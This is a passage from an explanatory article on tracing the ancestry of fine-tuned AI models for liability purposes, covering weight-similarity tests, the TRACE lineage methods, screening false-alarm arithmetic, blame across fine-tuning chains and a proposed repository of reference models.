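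The new score did better than the simple comparison when someone had disguised the model. A thief can shuffle the units inside each layer, and rearrange the weights to match, without changing the model's answers. Thakur and Khoury did this to derivatives of four public model families with around 7 billion parameters. The simple comparison lost more than 93% of its signal in each case, while the new score did not change.

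The tests also covered public models that share the architecture of Meta's LLaMA-2. The chat version of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, a fine-tune, scored above 0.99 against the base, while seven independently trained models all scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, which was trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. That is still far above the unrelated models, but heavy retraining clearly weakens the trace. Modifiers who retrain heavily are also the most likely to cross the EU's one-third line.

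The test did not identify distilled models as descendants. In the benchmark of small language models, students trained from fresh weights to imitate a teacher scored about 0.002, much like unrelated models, while the lowest score for a real descendant was 0.855. This result is correct for a test of inherited weights, because a student inherits its teacher's behaviour but not its weights. A regulator therefore could not use the test to enforce a rule on distillation like the one that New York dropped.

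Someone who can alter the weights freely may be able to defeat the test. In an experiment on toy networks, Thakur and Khoury searched for small changes that would lower the score while preserving the model's performance. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by only 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level increased it by 12%. They do not claim that the test would resist other attacks.

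The test also requires two models of the same depth and width. Its score is the same in both directions, so it cannot tell a parent from its child. With *n* independent models for comparison, the strongest possible formal result is a probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) that an unrelated model would score as high. For LLaMA-2, seven independent models give 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%, despite the large gap between the scores. Reaching the customary 5% would take 19 independently trained models of identical design, and most architectures probably don't have that many.

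### Working out which model came first

In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues published a way to infer which of two related models was derived from the other. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and a child model that starts from its parent's weights inherits most of that increase. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to given text, which some interfaces provide, but not its weights.

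For each task that someone in the family might have used for fine-tuning, the investigator takes a set of examples and calculates

*δ* = (average log-probability under the child) − (average log-probability under the candidate parent).

If the candidate really is the parent, exactly one task should have a large positive *δ*, the one used for the latest fine-tune. A grandparent would show at least two such tasks. If the investigator has the relationship backwards, at least one *δ* should be negative. The score for each ordered pair combines these expectations:

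score = largest *δ* − max(second-largest *δ*, size of the most negative *δ*).

Suppose that someone fine-tuned a base model on mathematics to make model A, and someone else fine-tuned A on translation to make model B. With invented but typical values, the scores would be:

| Candidate parent and child | *δ* for mathematics | *δ* for translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as parent of B | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
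| Base as parent of B | +1.0 | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| B as parent of A | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A is correctly the best candidate for B's parent. A standard algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested this method, called TRACE-Edge, on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had built from three base models. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a seven-model tree. A variant called TRACE-Set lists the tasks on which each model improved over the base and searches for a parent whose list is one task shorter. It was correct 84% of the time.

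Those figures depend on having the actual training examples. With other examples from the same sources, accuracy fell to 56% for TRACE-Edge and 50% for TRACE-Set, compared with 51% for a method that uses only the similarity of answers and is told which model is the base. An investigator could get the examples through a court order or from a cooperative modifier, but someone studying an anonymous upload usually could not.

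The experiments also assumed a known base model, a complete list of possible fine-tuning tasks, no missing generations and no merging. Real model families on Hugging Face break all of these assumptions. Researchers have few long families to study. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a collection of declared derivatives with 383 chains of one step, 118 of two and 13 of three.

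### Ten derivatives among 10,000 models

A precision of 90–95% depends partly on the share of real derivatives among the models tested. All 100 suspects in Nikolić and colleagues' first benchmark were derivatives, as were 383 of the 531 in the second. If a regulator searched a model-sharing site for copies of one dangerous model, most of the models there would not be derivatives of it, so precision could be much lower.

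Suppose the regulator screens 10,000 models, and 10 of them descend from the dangerous one. The test finds 85% of real derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. The expected results are

0.85 × 10 = 8.5 true hits and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only about 8% of the flagged models would be real derivatives, and the test would miss one or two of the ten. The false-alarm rate largely determines how useful the screening is:

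| False-alarm rate | True hits | False hits | Share of flagged models that are real derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 8.5 | 10 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 8.5 | 1 | 89% |

The published results do not give this rate exactly. At 2,000 prompts, the figures for the smaller-model benchmark imply about 295 correct verdicts and 26 wrong ones. If all the wrong verdicts involved the 148 independent models, the test would have flagged 17% of them. However, a false alarm matters here only if it points to the one dangerous model. If the false alarms were spread evenly over the 57 possible bases, each base would be wrongly identified as the source of about 0.3% of independent models, though real errors probably cluster around bases that resemble many other models.

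A flag from this kind of screening therefore justifies investigating a model but not ordering its removal. The regulator could read the flagged models' cards and compare their weights, which are public. If the weight comparison caught every real derivative, also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and made errors independently of the first screening, it would leave about 8.5 true hits and one false one.

The same result is much stronger evidence when only one model is suspected. A positive result multiplies the odds that the model is a derivative by 0.85 ÷ 0.01 = 85. If other evidence, such as an identifier in the software or a former employee's testimony, put the probability at 50%, a positive result would raise it to about 99%. The test could then help meet the civil standard of proof. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the test misses 15% of real derivatives and a careful modifier may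 have disguised the model.

A correct positive result indicates that two models are related, but it does not identify who made the derivative, whether they had permission or how many other people changed the model in between. Thakur and Khoury describe their score as "not a legal determination" and recommend combining it with release records and human review.

### Ancestry and cause

If the customer hospitalized because of the pool company's chatbot proves that the chatbot was built from a particular open-weight model, that identifies another possible defendant. But the chatbot would descend from that model even if the model had refused the dangerous question every time, so the customer still has to show which change produced the answer.

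The side-by-side comparison that Hacker and Holweg propose can help here. The original developer would test and document its model in general use, and the modifier would test the new version in its intended setting. If a company adapted a chatbot to decide who is eligible for car insurance, for example, the comparison would show whether discriminatory answers came from the base model or from the company's fine-tuning data.

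A fair comparison keeps everything except the weights the same, including the instructions, the documents the models can consult and the temperature, which controls how random their answers are. Otherwise testers may blame the weights for an error that came from an outdated manual. Because answers vary, testers also have to repeat each question many times.

For a longer chain, an investigator can test each version in turn. Suppose the pool company used a model that two other people had already fine-tuned, and the versions give the dangerous answer this often in 1,000 attempts:

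| Version | Dangerous answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2 |
| After the first fine-tune | 4 |
| After the second fine-tune | 118 |
| After the pool company's fine-tune | 120 |

The differences at the first and last steps are small enough to be chance, so the evidence suggests that the person who made the second fine-tune caused the increase. But the investigator needs a copy of every version, and people sometimes delete models or never publish them. Without the middle two versions, the pool company would appear to have caused the whole increase.

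Some changes cause far more harm together than separately. Suppose one fine-tune alone raises the number of dangerous answers from 2 to 10, another alone raises it from 2 to 12, and both together raise it to 120. If the first fine-tune is tested first, it adds 8 and the second adds 110. In the reverse order, the second adds 10 and the first adds 108. The experiment can't determine how to divide the blame, or whether either person who fine-tuned the model was careless.

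### A library of reference models

Side-by-side testing is possible only if someone has kept the base model. A company may retire a closed model, and an open one may disappear from the site that hosted it. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would submit unmodified reference versions of their general-purpose models. A companion registry would record the main features of modified versions. The EU's database under the AI Act covers only high-risk systems and holds descriptions, not the models themselves.

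One proposal would use a legal presumption to encourage developers to submit reference versions of their models. If a modified model caused harm and its original developer had not submitted a reference version, a court would presume that the fault lay in the base model. The developer could rebut this with verifiable documents, or by showing the evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. Courts are unlikely to create such a presumption, so legislators would have to write it into law.

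Weight files range from gigabytes to terabytes. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Hacker and Holweg consider storing such files manageable, but think that storing the training data as well would be impractical. Secrecy is probably the greater difficulty. For a company that sells access to a closed model, the weights are its most valuable trade secret, and a library of such weights would be an obvious target for theft. The confidential alternative matters because the presumption would put pressure on these companies.

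Comparative testing also takes expertise that small firms may not have. Hacker and Holweg would let these firms rely mainly on consequence scanning, codes of conduct and template documents, but the firms' liability would stay the same. A small firm that relied on these methods could comply with the rules and still have no test results to show a court.

The registry of modified models would have the same weakness as the base-model field on Hugging Face, because it would depend on what modifiers chose to declare. Provenance tests could check some of the entries by comparing a modified model with its declared parent. The output test produces the fewest false matches in this situation. Its precision rose to almost 100% when Nikolić and colleagues gave it a named candidate.
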